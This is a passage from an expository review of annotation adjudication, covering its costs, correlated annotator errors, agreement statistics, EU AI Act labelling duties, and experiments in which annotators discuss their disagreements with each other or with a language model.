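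Cunningham and colleagues write that resolving conflicts can help a team identify possible biases and create a more inclusive dataset. This is plausible, but the survey didn't include a question about whether discussions had ever exposed a bias or changed any labels. Only 11 respondents (23.4%) had any experience mitigating bias in training data, so it's doubtful that most of the 30 used this time to look for bias. They could just as well have been clarifying guidelines or correcting mistakes. The researchers planned to ask a later focus group what the conflicts were, but the published findings don't include an answer.

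Pressure to work quickly may leave annotators little time to resolve disagreements. In the focus group, a language engineer who had spent about two years as an annotator recalled that speed had mattered much more than quality because the team had deadlines to meet. In the survey, 15 of the 47 respondents said that projects judged annotators partly by how fast they worked. On such projects, stopping to question a label can hurt an annotator's evaluation.

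Teams also need to know something about their annotators to interpret a disagreement. Kapania, Taylor and Wang (2023) interviewed 16 practitioners and surveyed 44 for *A Hunt for the Snark*, a study of annotator diversity. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the main obstacles it identified were too little information about annotators, fragmented operations and competing priorities. If one department hires the annotators and another reviews their labels, the reviewer may have no way of knowing that the person who keeps objecting is the only one who speaks the dialect. More time for discussion would help only if the annotator mentioned this.

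### What adjudication costs

Project accounts give firmer figures than these self-reports. The clearest come from OntoNotes, a large annotated text collection whose adjudicators reviewed every disagreement. *To Annotate More Accurately or to Annotate More* (Dligach, Nielsen and Palmer, 2010) used its records for 215 common verbs. Two annotators independently labelled the verb's sense in each sentence, and a more experienced person settled the 14% of cases where they differed.

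One label cost $0.0833 and one adjudication cost another $0.10. These figures exclude training, guidelines and other start-up costs. The average cost per item was therefore

2 × $0.0833 + 0.14 × $0.10 ≈ $0.18

This average covers all items with two labels, and most of those items needed no adjudication. An item on which the annotators disagreed cost about $0.27. At an assumed wage of $10 an hour, the price of a label would cover 30 seconds of work and the price of an adjudication 36 seconds. An adjudicator who earned more would have had less time per decision.

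The dataset contained 66,228 examples. At these rates, labeling every example once costs about $5,500. Labeling them all a second time to find disagreements costs another $5,500, and adjudicating the roughly 9,300 disagreements costs about $930.

Adjudication normally misses bias that annotators share, but an adjudicator could look for it by also reviewing the items they agreed on. At the same rates, reviewing all of these items would raise the total cost from about $12,000 to about $17,700, while reviewing a random one in twenty would add less than $300. These estimates assume that agreed items take as long to review as disputed ones. The extra review would be useful only if the adjudicator didn't share the bias.

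Dligach and colleagues asked whether even the second label was worth buying. They spent the same amount on labels in each of three ways, trained classifiers on those labels to identify verb senses, and tested the classifiers on adjudicated data.

| How the team spends the money | Share of items it can afford to label | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One label per item | 100% | 82.99% |
| Two labels, with adjudication | 46% | 81.13% |
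| Two labels, dropping disagreements | 43% after dropping | 80.78% |

Adjudication improved the labels. With the same number of training items, classifiers reached 81.13% accuracy with adjudicated labels and 80.21% with single ones. But the same budget covered more than twice as many items with single labels, and classifiers trained on these larger sets were more accurate, on average, at every level of spending the study examined.

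This result is less decisive for a team worried about bias. Earlier work had warned that annotators might consistently favour one label for a certain kind of difficult item, and that a classifier would learn the same preference. Dligach and colleagues replied that single labelling still gave better results on average across the 215 verbs, but an average can hide harm to a small group. For example, if a tenth of posts are in dialect, and a classifier gets five percentage points worse on those but improves by three points on the rest, its overall accuracy still rises by 2.2 points. The test labels also came from the same annotation process, so any bias that the annotators and adjudicators shared would have counted as correct.

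The second label also lets a team measure agreement and so find badly defined categories, a benefit the accuracy figures leave out. The OntoNotes team used low agreement to find verbs whose senses it had defined badly, and revising those definitions usually improved agreement. Dligach and colleagues left open how best to treat disagreements in test data, where adding more items doesn't compensate for wrong answers in the same way.

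Harder tasks take much longer per item. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether AI tutors undermine students' learning, for example by handing over answers. In the first round of checks, undergraduates earning $5 an hour needed about 2.5 minutes for a single question and 6 minutes for a longer conversation. Each of them labelled 150 questions and 100 conversations, or about 16 hours of work and $81 in pay per person. The undergraduates then discussed their disagreements, and a senior researcher decided any that remained. The paper doesn't report how long either step took.

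Expert labour raises the cost further. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that labelling and adjudicating their set of 41 papers cost about €6,300 in staff time, or roughly €150 per paper, but they don't separate the two tasks. Their 12 annotators included two professors and two postdoctoral researchers, and each paper needed at least two independent readings before any discussion. Klie coded 591 papers alone in a little over 100 hours, or about ten minutes per paper. A second coder would have doubled those hours, and comparing answers would have added more. Klie and colleagues say they used one coder because time and money were limited and the task required expertise, and they recommend more than one set of annotations for any future study.

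### How few disagreements reach an adjudicator

In OntoNotes, every disagreement went to an adjudicator. Many teams save money by first settling most disagreements by vote, which greatly reduces the number an adjudicator has to review. For *Swiss4Arg* (Conrad, Rezkellah and colleagues, 2026), annotators read official Swiss voting brochures and marked claims, supporting reasons, and which statements support or attack others. The brochures exist in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and each language had three annotators. Because the four versions have the same content, the team pooled all 12 votes on each label. It calls the whole process adjudication, including the voting.

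| | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All annotators agreed | 2,573 | 47% |
| A vote settled the disagreement | 2,784 | 51% |
| The vote was tied and an adjudicator decided | 107 | 2% |
| Total | 5,464 | 100% |

The annotators disagreed on 2,891 labels, and the adjudicator decided fewer than 4% of them. Ties are also a poor guide to where bias might be. With two possible answers, a 7–5 split shows almost as much disagreement as a 6–6 split, but only the 6–6 split would reach the adjudicator.

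Conrad and colleagues found a consistent difference between annotators by comparing their individual labels, without using the 107 tied votes. The Italian group labelled 42% of segments as claims, compared with 26% to 29% in each of the other languages, although the texts were equivalent. The team compared the annotators pair by pair and traced most of the gap to one member of the Italian group, who used "claim" much more freely than the rest. Another member agreed closely with the French and German annotators, so the translation is an unlikely cause. The team has published the individual labels alongside the final ones.

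Pooling the votes also limited this annotator's effect on the final labels, because the annotator cast one vote in 12 instead of the one in three it would have been if the Italian group had settled its own labels. The annotator's labels give the team a specific pattern to investigate, which a list of tied votes would not. They don't establish that the annotator was wrong, since the line between a claim and a premise is often unclear.

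Hazra and colleagues used a similar filter in the final round of checks on SafeTutors. Three crowd workers judged whether each item matched the type of risk its creators had assigned, answering "aligned", "not aligned" or "unsure". A senior researcher stepped in only when the workers gave three different answers, which happened for 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%). When two workers answered "aligned" and the third answered "not aligned", the majority answer stood, even though those answers directly contradict each other.

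The researcher reviewed a small minority of the items, but the share may be higher than 4.2% because the paper's counts conflict. It gives totals of 3,600 items and 10,800 labels, but 24 workers labelling 150 items each, also according to the paper, would have produced only 3,600 labels. At three labels per item, those would cover 1,200 items, and the 152 reviewed would be 12.7% of them. If each review took as long as a first-pass label had taken the undergraduates, all 152 would have taken between 6 and 15 hours.

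As a second check, the researcher reviewed items that the undergraduates had accepted as realistic, scientifically sound questions but that doctoral students with teaching experience had judged a poor match for the assigned risk. Of the 1,500 items, 57 had such conflicts. The researcher removed 21 of them and kept the other 36 with a flag in the dataset. Comparing two groups with different expertise can expose a problem even when everyone within one group agrees. Later users can see the conflict only for the 36 flagged items.

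### What EU law will require

Teams currently decide for themselves how much adjudication to do and how much to disclose. The European Union's AI Act will limit that freedom for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 10 sets rules for the data that developers use to train, validate and test these systems, and the rules expressly cover annotation and labelling. Developers must examine the data for biases that are likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be as free of errors as possible for its purpose.

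Article 10 does not specify how many people should label an item, who should settle disagreements or whether the developer should keep the individual labels. Keeping only the final labels makes the required examination harder. The Act separately requires technical documentation for regulators that describes labelling procedures where relevant, so regulators may learn how a team settled its disagreements even if the public does not.

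These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Ordinary content moderation is not on the list, so a company that trains a filter for offensive posts will generally have no duty under Article 10 to examine its labels for bias.

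## Which biases adjudication can detect in principle

Suppose some annotators wrongly flag harmless posts in African American English as offensive. The argument that adjudication will expose this has five premises:

1. The annotators differ in the bias, so the affected posts cause disagreement.
2. Those posts get labels from more than one annotator.
3. Someone reviews the conflicting labels.
4. The reviewer doesn't share the bias.
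5. Someone looks for a pattern across many posts instead of settling each one separately.

If only the first four are true, a team can still correct many wrong labels, but it won't know to look for the same mistake elsewhere in the dataset.

### Biases that annotators share

Annotators often differ in consistent ways. In a case study of labels for whether one sentence follows from another, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) attributes disagreement largely to individual annotators' stable tendencies, not just to ambiguous items.

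Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *The Science of Data Collection*, compare annotators to survey interviewers, each of whom slightly shifts the answers they collect. With few interviewers these shifts can bias the results, but with many they cancel out, so survey organisations use many interviewers and don't let any one of them dominate. The shifts cancel only if they average zero, as the statistical model assumes, so a bias that the interviewers share would remain.

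A team's own practices can create a shared bias. Some teams show annotators a suggested label to confirm or correct, and Eckman and colleagues cite research in which annotators trusted the suggestions too much and missed errors. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out that long-term collaborators may agree because they know what the research is for, not because they are following the written guidelines. AI annotators can share a bias because they belong to the same model family or learned from the same data, according to *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on quality control.

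### A model of correlated errors

Suppose two annotators each mislabel an item with probability *e*, and their errors have correlation *r*. At *r* = 0 they err independently, and at *r* = 1 they always err together. The probability that both are wrong is

P(both wrong) = *e*² + *r* *e*(1 − *e*)

Each annotator is the only one wrong with probability *e* − P(both wrong). Adding this up for the two of them gives

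P(disagree) = 2*e*(1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)

If each annotator wrongly flags 30% of harmless dialect posts, the results are:

| Correlation of errors | They disagree | Both are wrong | Both are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 9% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 19.5% | 59.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 30% | 70% |

A perfect adjudicator who sees only the disputed posts will correct all of them but miss the posts that both annotators got wrong. If each annotator mislabels 30% of posts and their errors are independent, adjudication reduces the error rate to 9%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the rate falls only to 19.5%, and if the correlation is 1, it stays at 30%.

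Agreement is highest when the annotators share the bias completely. Kappa calculated on these harmless posts alone would equal *r*, so a score of 1 would mean that the annotators make exactly the same mistakes. In a whole dataset, annotators also agree because they are both right, and kappa doesn't distinguish this agreement from shared mistakes.

Adding annotators helps only where their errors are independent. Suppose the correlation of 0.5 arises because annotators judge half of the posts identically and the other half independently. Then all the annotators would still be wrong on about 15% of the posts, whether there were five of them or fifty.

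Medical researchers have a similar problem when they compare two diagnostic tests. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for test makers illustrates it with invented results for 220 people. A new test and an established but imperfect one agree on 211 of them, and both are wrong about seven of those. If the tests' errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one shared error.

Some investigators run a definitive test on only the nine people about whom the two tests disagree, then change the established test's results to match the definitive ones. Agreement between the two tests appears to rise from 95.9% to 99.5%. The new test seems to detect 45 of 46 people with the condition, when it really detects 44 of 51. The FDA notes that settling the disagreements by coin flip would also improve apparent agreement. It knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy by resolving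 only the disagreements, and says investigators must also check at least some of the people on whom the tests agree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, also warns that resolving only the disagreements gives biased estimates.

### Items with one label or no reviewer

Annotators can't disagree about an item that only one of them has labeled. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, write that many teams collect a single label per item, either to save money or because qualified annotators are hard to find, and label only a subset more than once to measure agreement.

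Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 harmless dialect posts, and a random 100 of them get a second label. If each annotator wrongly flags 30% of these posts, independently of the others, the team will have about 42 disputes to review. That may be enough to notice the problem, but about 270 of the other 900 posts will have wrong labels that no adjudicator sees. Settling the disputes won't correct those labels, so the team has to relabel those posts too.

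A team without a reviewer can still find a bias by comparing annotators' individual labels, as Conrad and colleagues did with the Swiss voting brochures.

### Reviewers with the same bias

An adjudicator who shares an annotator's bias can make the labels worse. If annotator A flags a harmless post because they don't know its dialect, and annotator B correctly leaves it unflagged, an adjudicator who doesn't know the dialect either may side with A. Over many posts, B would lose most of the disputes about dialect, and a team that treats the adjudicator's decisions as correct would conclude that B needs retraining.

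Reviewers may also favour labels that fit what they already believe. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that this can lead them to miss wrong labels or judge acceptable ones too harshly.

Asking more reviewers doesn't necessarily reveal a bias they share. Yang and colleagues model a platform that asks one reviewer after another whether a label is right. Suppose reviewers normally approve 80% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones, but a shared preference for longer answers makes them approve 80% of the wrong labels that favour the longer answer. The platform initially assigns one of these wrong labels a 70% probability of being correct, and eight of ten reviewers approve it. If the platform treats their answers as independent, it will raise that probability to 99.99%.

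That is far too confident, because reviewers would approve a correct label just as often without the bias. If the platform initially gave the bias a 50% chance of being present, its confidence should settle at 70% no matter how many reviewers it asks. Asking someone to label the item from scratch can help, provided the bias affects new labels differently from approvals.

An arbitrator may share the reviewers' bias. In this example, an arbitrator who is normally right 95% of the time would get only 54% of these mislabelled items right if they were as biased as the reviewers.

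Yang and colleagues use a model to decide whether to request another review, a new label or an arbitrator. The model tracks the joint probability of whether the label is correct and whether a bias is present. In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, this reduced the expected cost of errors and checks by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking the label and the bias separately. But the simulations assume that the platform already knows which biases to consider and how strongly they affect each kind of check, which a team using adjudication to look for an unknown bias wouldn't know.

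### Testing the direction of disagreements

An adjudicator who settles a dispute over one post written in dialect learns that annotator A made a mistake, but someone has to compare many disputes to find out whether A tends to make that mistake.

McNemar's test checks whether the disagreements between two annotators lean one way more than chance would explain. If only A flagged *b* items and only B flagged *c*, the test statistic is

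(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

For the 15-to-5 split in the earlier kappa example, this is 10² / 20 = 5, which is above the usual cut-off of 3.84 (a 5% chance of a false alarm). Like the table itself, the test can't show which annotator is right. It also excludes every item on which they agree, so it can't detect a bias they share equally.

The team needs enough disputes for the test to work. A split of 6 to 2 has the same ratio as 15 to 5, but with only eight disputes, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time.

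Testing each kind of post separately can show where A and B differ. Suppose ten of the 20 disputed posts are in dialect and only A flagged them, while the other ten split evenly. A 10-to-0 split in either direction would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time, so the difference seems to be specific to dialect. If only B had flagged the other ten, the overall split would have been 10 to 10, and a single test on all 20 would have missed two strong slants.

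Running many tests also produces false alarms. Twelve annotators form 66 pairs, and about three of those would show a significant difference at the 5% level even if no two annotators differed. A team should therefore treat a positive result as a reason to read the posts or repeat the test on new ones.

Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, suggest another check for tasks with three or more labels, which is to test whether one annotator's label predicts the other's on the items they disagree about. If one annotator often labels rhetorical questions as yes/no questions and the other labels them correctly, the same pair of labels will keep recurring. The check is useless with only two labels, because annotators who disagree always give opposite answers. Reidsma and Carletta add that finding no relationship doesn't rule out a pattern, since there may be too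 few items labeled by more than one annotator.

### Why high agreement is no safeguard

Many researchers treat a kappa or alpha of 0.8 as a guarantee of good labels, and 0.67 as tolerable. Reidsma and Carletta trace this rule to a 1980 comment by Krippendorff, who developed alpha. He was discussing studies that look for correlations between variables, and his argument applied only if the disagreement was random. He also advised researchers to look for patterns in the disagreement, but language technology researchers have rarely done so.

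Reidsma and Carletta tested the rule in a simulation, where they knew the correct labels. They generated 3,000 items with five possible labels and added errors to the labels to imitate human annotators. They then trained a classifier on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the simulated annotators' labels and once against the correct ones. They repeated this with errors of different kinds and amounts.

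Random annotation errors had little effect on the classifier, even at very low kappa. It scored better against the correct labels than against the annotators' labels, because some of its predictions that disagreed with the annotators were correct.

By contrast, when the annotators overused the least common label, the classifier learned to overuse it too. Some of its mistakes then matched the annotators' test labels and counted as correct. At low enough kappa, this made the classifier look better than it was.

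The stronger the relationship between the items' features and the correct labels, the lower kappa had to be before the inflated scores appeared. With a very strong relationship, they appeared only below about 0.55. With a moderate or strong one, they appeared at values researchers commonly accept, and with a weak one they could appear even above 0.8. The simulation used one feature and one kind of systematic error, so these figures aren't thresholds for other datasets. But they show that a kappa of 0.8 doesn't rule out the possibility that a classifier's test score is inflated.

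High accuracy doesn't prevent bias either. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates a drug study in which three annotators label adverse events. One makes random errors, which pull the drug's estimated effect towards zero. The other two are more accurate overall but make systematic errors, such as undercounting adverse events in the control group. Their errors distort the estimate more than the random ones do, and in opposite directions from each other.

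Artstein and Poesio object that what a classifier can learn from the labels is a separate question from whether the labels mean anything. Agreement is a minimum requirement for meaningful labels, but Artstein and Poesio accept that it isn't proof, since two observers "may well share the same prejudice".

Artstein and Poesio also propose a measure of how far annotators' label rates differ, which they call annotator bias. It is the difference between chance agreement as calculated for Scott's pi and for kappa. Pi is like kappa but uses the annotators' pooled label rates. In the earlier example, annotator bias is 0.580 − 0.575 = 0.005, and pi is 0.524 compared with a kappa of 0.529. The gap is easy to miss, although three-quarters of the disagreements go in the same direction. If both annotators flagged 35% of posts, their annotator bias would be zero even if both were much too strict.

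In *The Kappa Statistic*, Di Eugenio and Glass (2004) criticised kappa because it rises as annotators' label rates diverge, even when the amount of agreement stays the same. Artstein and Poesio defend this behaviour with the example of two stock analysts, an optimist who tends to recommend buying and a pessimist who tends to recommend selling. They agree less often than two like-minded analysts would, but when they do agree, their advice is more trustworthy. By the same reasoning, a team worried about shared bias should choose annotators who are likely to have different leanings, and accept a lower agreement score.

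### Reviewing items on which annotators agree

A team can look for shared errors by reviewing a random sample of the items its annotators agreed on. If 5% of those items are wrong, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one error, because the probability that *n* items contain no errors is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 59. At the OntoNotes rate of ten cents per adjudication, reviewing 59 items would cost about $6. If only 1% of the agreed items were wrong, the team would need to review 299 for the same chance of finding an error.

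These figures are for large datasets. Klie and colleagues recommend an exact calculation for small batches, where a sample covers a large share of the items. In a batch of 200 agreed items with ten errors, reviewing 51 would be enough.

They also propose acceptance sampling, a method the US military originally used to check equipment on delivery. The team rejects a batch if the sample contains more than a set number of errors. This doesn't produce an estimate of the error rate, but it can require up to 50% fewer checks. A team that checks 59 items and rejects the batch after a single error will reject about 45% of batches in which only 1% of labels are wrong. Checking more items and permitting a few errors would avoid many of those rejections.

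A sample drawn from the whole dataset is inefficient if the errors are concentrated in a small group. Suppose a tenth of the agreed posts are in dialect, a quarter of those are wrong, and all the others are right. The team would need to review 119 random posts for a 95% chance of finding an error, but only 11 if it sampled dialect posts alone. Sampling this way requires the team to suspect dialect and be able to identify those posts. A general sample is still useful for finding biases nobody has thought of.

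To establish a bias rather than a single error, the team has to compare error rates between kinds of posts, which takes a larger sample. The reviewer also shouldn't see the existing labels, because knowing that the annotators agreed could influence the decision.

### Why reviewing labels can't reveal skewed selection

Suppose 10% of a platform's posts are in dialect but only 2% of the posts in a dataset are. An adjudicator could correct every wrong label in the dataset, and the share would still be 2%. Nothing in the labels shows that it should be 10%. To detect the gap, the team needs information from outside the dataset, such as a random sample of the platform's posts.

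In medical testing, the FDA calls a similar problem spectrum bias. Some studies include only very healthy people and people with severe disease, leaving out the intermediate cases that are usually harder to diagnose. The test then looks more accurate than it will be in practice. Rechecking the participants' diagnoses wouldn't solve this, so the FDA recommends including people from the full range of disease and from different demographic groups.

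Skewed selection can also hide label bias. In the FDA's example, the two tests agree on 88.2% of people with the condition and 98.2% of people without it. Quadrupling the number of people without it raises overall agreement from 95.9% to 97.5%, although neither test has changed. Similarly, if annotators disagree more about dialect posts than about other posts, a dataset with few dialect posts will show higher overall agreement than one with many.

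A dataset with fewer dialect posts will also contain fewer disputes that could reveal the problem. If annotators disagree on 21% of dialect posts, a dataset of 1,000 posts would produce about 21 such disputes if 10% of the posts were in dialect, but only about four if 2% were. Four disputes are too few for McNemar's test, because the probability of all four going the same way by chance is 12.5%.

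## Experiments in which annotators discuss their disagreements

If only one of three annotators gives the correct answer, a majority vote discards it. In a discussion, that annotator has a chance to persuade the other two. *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) cites psychological research in which groups outperformed even their most knowledgeable member. But the annotator who is right may instead give in because they are outnumbered or because someone else sounds more certain. The annotators agree in either case, so the agreed label doesn't show which happened. Experiments can help distinguish the two outcomes, at least on tasks with reference labels.

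### Groups of three with one dissenter

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) recruited 316 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for two tasks. One was to decide whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic. Sarcasm has no agreed definition, and the 40 reviews came from those that had split earlier annotators three to two. The other was to decide whether a sentence expresses that a person lived or died in a particular place. Official guidelines define these relations, and 25 of the 40 sentences had reference labels.

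The experiment had four stages:

1. Each worker labelled ten items alone, rated their confidence and highlighted the words that supported their answer.
2. Workers joined groups of three in which exactly one member disagreed with the other two about an item. Each had to write at least one message explaining their label.
3. Each wrote at least one more message and then privately chose a final answer, which could be either label or "irresolvable".
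4. The workers saw one another's final answers and explained why the dispute had or hadn't ended.

Each of the four stages took about 15 minutes and paid $1, and workers who finished all four earned a $2 bonus, for a total of $6 for an hour's work. Three workers therefore cost about $1.80 per item, compared with about $0.27 for a disputed item in OntoNotes. The stages started an hour apart, and more than a fifth of the workers dropped out. The analysis covers 308 groups, of which 206 still had all three members and 102 had two, one on each side.

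Workers gave different reasons for disagreement on the two tasks, and some of those reasons changed after they had talked:

| Reason workers gave | Relation, before | Relation, after | Sarcasm, before | Sarcasm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | 49% | 24% | 4% | 4% |
| Contradictory evidence | 18% | 11% | 43% | 23% |
| Fuzzy definition | not reported | 28% | not reported | 43% |

The instructions for the relation task told workers not to rely on information that wasn't in the sentence. Some may have learned from the discussion that the context they wanted was irrelevant.

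Schaekermann and colleagues counted a dispute as resolved if everyone in the group chose the same one of the two labels. They don't report what share of disputes were resolved. Groups were less likely to agree when members blamed the dispute on subjectivity, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. The type of task, sarcasm or relations, had no significant effect on agreement. Few workers chose the "irresolvable" option, which accounts for about 3% of all labels on each task, including those nobody discussed. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (2025) proposes a measure of ambiguity that uses a similar "can't solve" answer.

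Discussion made workers more accurate on the relation sentences that had reference labels. The gain was statistically significant, though the paper shows its size only in a graph. Two small comparison groups did not improve. One group of 24 workers labelled the items again, and another group of 26 saw who had agreed or disagreed with them but couldn't discuss it. The explanations workers gave each other therefore seem to have mattered more than a second look or knowing they were outnumbered.

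### Whether the majority wins

Schaekermann and colleagues also tested for groupthink, the tendency to go along with the group. Of the 136 groups that started with a 2–1 split, about half adopted the original majority's label. The researchers concluded that their design discourages groupthink.

The test doesn't support that conclusion very well, because "anything else" combines groups that adopted the dissenter's label with groups that never agreed. The published statistic fits a split of 73 to 63 but doesn't show which outcome was more common, so at least 46% of these groups must have agreed on the majority's label. If all the others had failed to agree, no dissenter would have won over a whole group, yet the test would have given the same result. A better test would include only resolved disputes and measure how often each side won when it was right.

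Evidence on whether dominant members get their way is also incomplete. Groups were more likely to agree when one member wrote much more than another, and their agreed label was more likely to be correct. This could mean that people who know the answer write more, but the analysis doesn't show whether the member who wrote the most prevailed. The researchers also recorded everyone's confidence but didn't report whether the more confident side tended to win.

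The experiment removed some of the usual pressures to agree. Workers used pseudonyms such as "Joyful Joliot", whereas members of a real team may know that one of them is senior. Nobody saw the others' final answers before choosing their own. But the experiment also paid workers a $0.50 bonus for each dispute in which the whole group chose the expert answer, so someone who privately disagreed with the others could earn it only by voting with them. Schaekermann and colleagues cite earlier research on pressure to agree, in which jurors who had to reach a unanimous verdict changed their minds more often and reported more confidence in the result.

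### A shared bias that survived discussion

*Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025) later rescored 1,003 labels from the 2018 experiment, covering 21 relation sentences with reference labels. Its percentages correspond to 530 wrong labels before discussion. In 506 of these, the worker had said that the sentence expressed the relation when it didn't. Workers made this mistake on about two thirds of the labels for sentences that didn't express the relation. This is a strong shared bias, although it has nothing to do with social groups.

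After discussion, 497 errors of this kind remained, and overall accuracy had risen only from 47.2% to 48.9%. The change was small partly because the rescored labels include some that nobody discussed, since too few people disagreed about them. Also, in disputes over sentences that most workers misread, the worker who is right tends to be outnumbered two to one.

### Written counter-arguments and live debate

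Discussion is expensive partly because people have to be online at the same time. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) tested a cheaper method in which workers never meet. Some workers write a justification for their answer, and anyone who later gives the opposite answer reads it and may switch. The test used 20 difficult sentences about whether someone had lived in a place.

In a trial on ten of these sentences, workers who only gave answers were right 59% of the time. Another group, who also wrote justifications and read counter-arguments, were right 71% of the time by the end. They had reached 66% before reading any counter-arguments, so more than half of the gain may have come from explaining their own answers. Drapeau and colleagues couldn't rule out that the two groups differed in other ways.

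Bad arguments also changed workers' answers. In an early prototype, almost as many workers abandoned a correct answer after reading a bad argument as corrected a wrong answer after reading a good one. The researchers then tried their own, better-written arguments on five sentences. Workers who read these changed their answers 46% of the time, compared with 20% for arguments by other workers, but the changed answers were no more likely to be correct.

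Drapeau and colleagues dealt with this by selecting workers whose justifications scored as complex on a readability formula. Selected workers were right 78% of the time after reconsidering, compared with 71% for all workers. The filter suits a task that depends on applying detailed rules, but it chooses people by how they write. Using it to choose annotators for posts in African American English could exclude some of the people who understand those posts best.

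MicroTalk, with the filter and the EM method described earlier, reached 84% accuracy, compared with 64% for EM alone and 58% for majority voting on the same budget. Adding more votes stopped helping after three or four workers, because most workers were wrong about the same sentences. Here, exchanging reasons corrected errors that voting couldn't, but it raised the median time for the 20 sentences from 15 minutes to 25.

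In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) compared this method with live debate. Their system pairs two workers who disagree and lets them argue in a chat window, where they can answer each other's specific points. All workers first had to pass a training quiz.

| | Written counter-argument | Live discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12 | 38 |
| Average gain in accuracy | 6.8 points | 16.7 points |
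| Arguments or discussions per worker | 16.8 | 7.7 |
| Average time for each | 13.6 seconds | 225.3 seconds |
| Pay for each | $0.05 | $0.50 |

A worker spent about 29 minutes in discussions and earned $3.85, compared with about four minutes and $0.84 for written arguments. Workers spent much of the extra time waiting for the other person to reply. Chen and colleagues recommend paying for discussions only when accuracy matters a great deal, as in a difficult test set. For training data, they suggest that more noisy labels may be better value.

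Workers also used Cicero for word puzzles with up to ten possible answers, and their accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. Only 12 people took part, and there was no comparison group. The researchers designed every puzzle to have one best answer, which gives a good argument an unusually strong advantage.

Chen and colleagues judged from the chat transcripts that 79% of changed answers in the relation task came from a convincing argument, 18% from a better understanding of the rules, and 3% from agreeing on what something in the question meant. None of these categories covers a worker who gives in while privately disagreeing. Each chat had one person on each side, so nobody was outnumbered in a chat. But the system can keep pairing people who disagree, so a worker with a rare answer may have to defend it against one opponent after another.

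Discussion may also correct particular labels without changing the habit that produced the errors. When workers later answered new relation questions alone, those who had discussed were right 73.9% of the time, compared with 69.3% for those who had read written arguments and 66.7% for those who had done neither, but these differences were not statistically significant. A team that wants to correct a bias across a dataset can't assume that annotators will apply what they learned to posts they didn't discuss.

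### Turning a discussion into a guideline

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, asked discussion groups to write a rule for future items instead of settling the item in front of them. Annotators first rated each item by marking a range of acceptable values on a scale, which separated two kinds of uncertainty. Wide ranges meant that individuals found the item ambiguous, while narrow ranges in different places meant that confident annotators disagreed.

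On a scale from 0 to 1, the ambiguity score is the average width of the ranges. For annotators *i* and *j*, let *o*ᵢⱼ be the share of *i*'s range that *j*'s range covers, and *w*ⱼ the width of *j*'s range, which is roughly the overlap to expect by chance. With *n* annotators, the disagreement score is

*D* = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (*o*ᵢⱼ − *w*ⱼ)

If one annotator marks the range 0.1–0.3 and another marks 0.7–0.9, ambiguity is 0.2 and disagreement is 0.2. If both mark 0.1–0.9, ambiguity is 0.8 and disagreement is −0.2. The first item needs discussion, and the second needs more context.

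Chen and Zhang tested this on 50 pairs of words that annotators rated for similarity and 50 Wikipedia comments that they rated for toxicity. Forty other workers, paid $20 each for an hour, discussed the items in groups of two or three and proposed guidelines. Removing duplicates left six guidelines for word similarity and five for toxicity, which cost about $73 each. New annotators then rated the items with the guidelines in front of them.

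For the 10% of items with the most disagreement, the disagreement score fell by 22.2% for word similarity and 11.2% for toxicity. These were only five items per task, each rated by about five people, so some scores were probably high by chance and would have fallen on any second measurement. A comparison with annotators who saw extra context instead of guidelines partly checks for this, because their disagreement on the same items did not fall significantly. Across all 50 items, the guidelines had no significant effect on either task, and average disagreement rose slightly.

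The guidelines may have been too narrow or too vague to help elsewhere. One reads "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." Under that rule, a comment proposing that a minority should lose the right to vote could count as non-toxic. Chen and Zhang measured whether annotators disagreed less, not whether the ratings were fairer or closer to those of the people a comment was about. Because a guideline applies to every future item, a bias shared by the few people who write it can spread well beyond the item they discussed. However, a written rule is easier to challenge than an annotator's unwritten bias.

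### A language model as discussion partner

Khadar and colleagues replaced the other workers with a language model, Claude 3 Haiku. They instructed it to question annotators Socratically, asking for evidence and alternative readings without offering an answer. Each of 133 participants labelled one sarcasm item and one relation item from the 2018 experiment, discussed both with the model, and could then change their labels.

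This setup is better suited to finding shared bias because participants discussed every label, even when no one disagreed, including mistakes that all the annotators of an item would have made. Their accuracy on the relation sentences with reference labels rose from 53.5% to 64.8%, a much larger gain than in the rescored 2018 data. But these participants were recruited from a different platform seven years later, and many of the 2018 labels had no discussion, so this isn't a fair comparison between a model and human partners.

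The gain also came entirely from one kind of sentence:

| | Labels | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human discussion, relation expressed | 258 | 234 | 242 |
| Human discussion, relation not expressed | 745 | 239 | 248 |
| Language model, relation expressed | 26 | 18 | 17 |
| Language model, relation not expressed | 45 | 20 | 29 |

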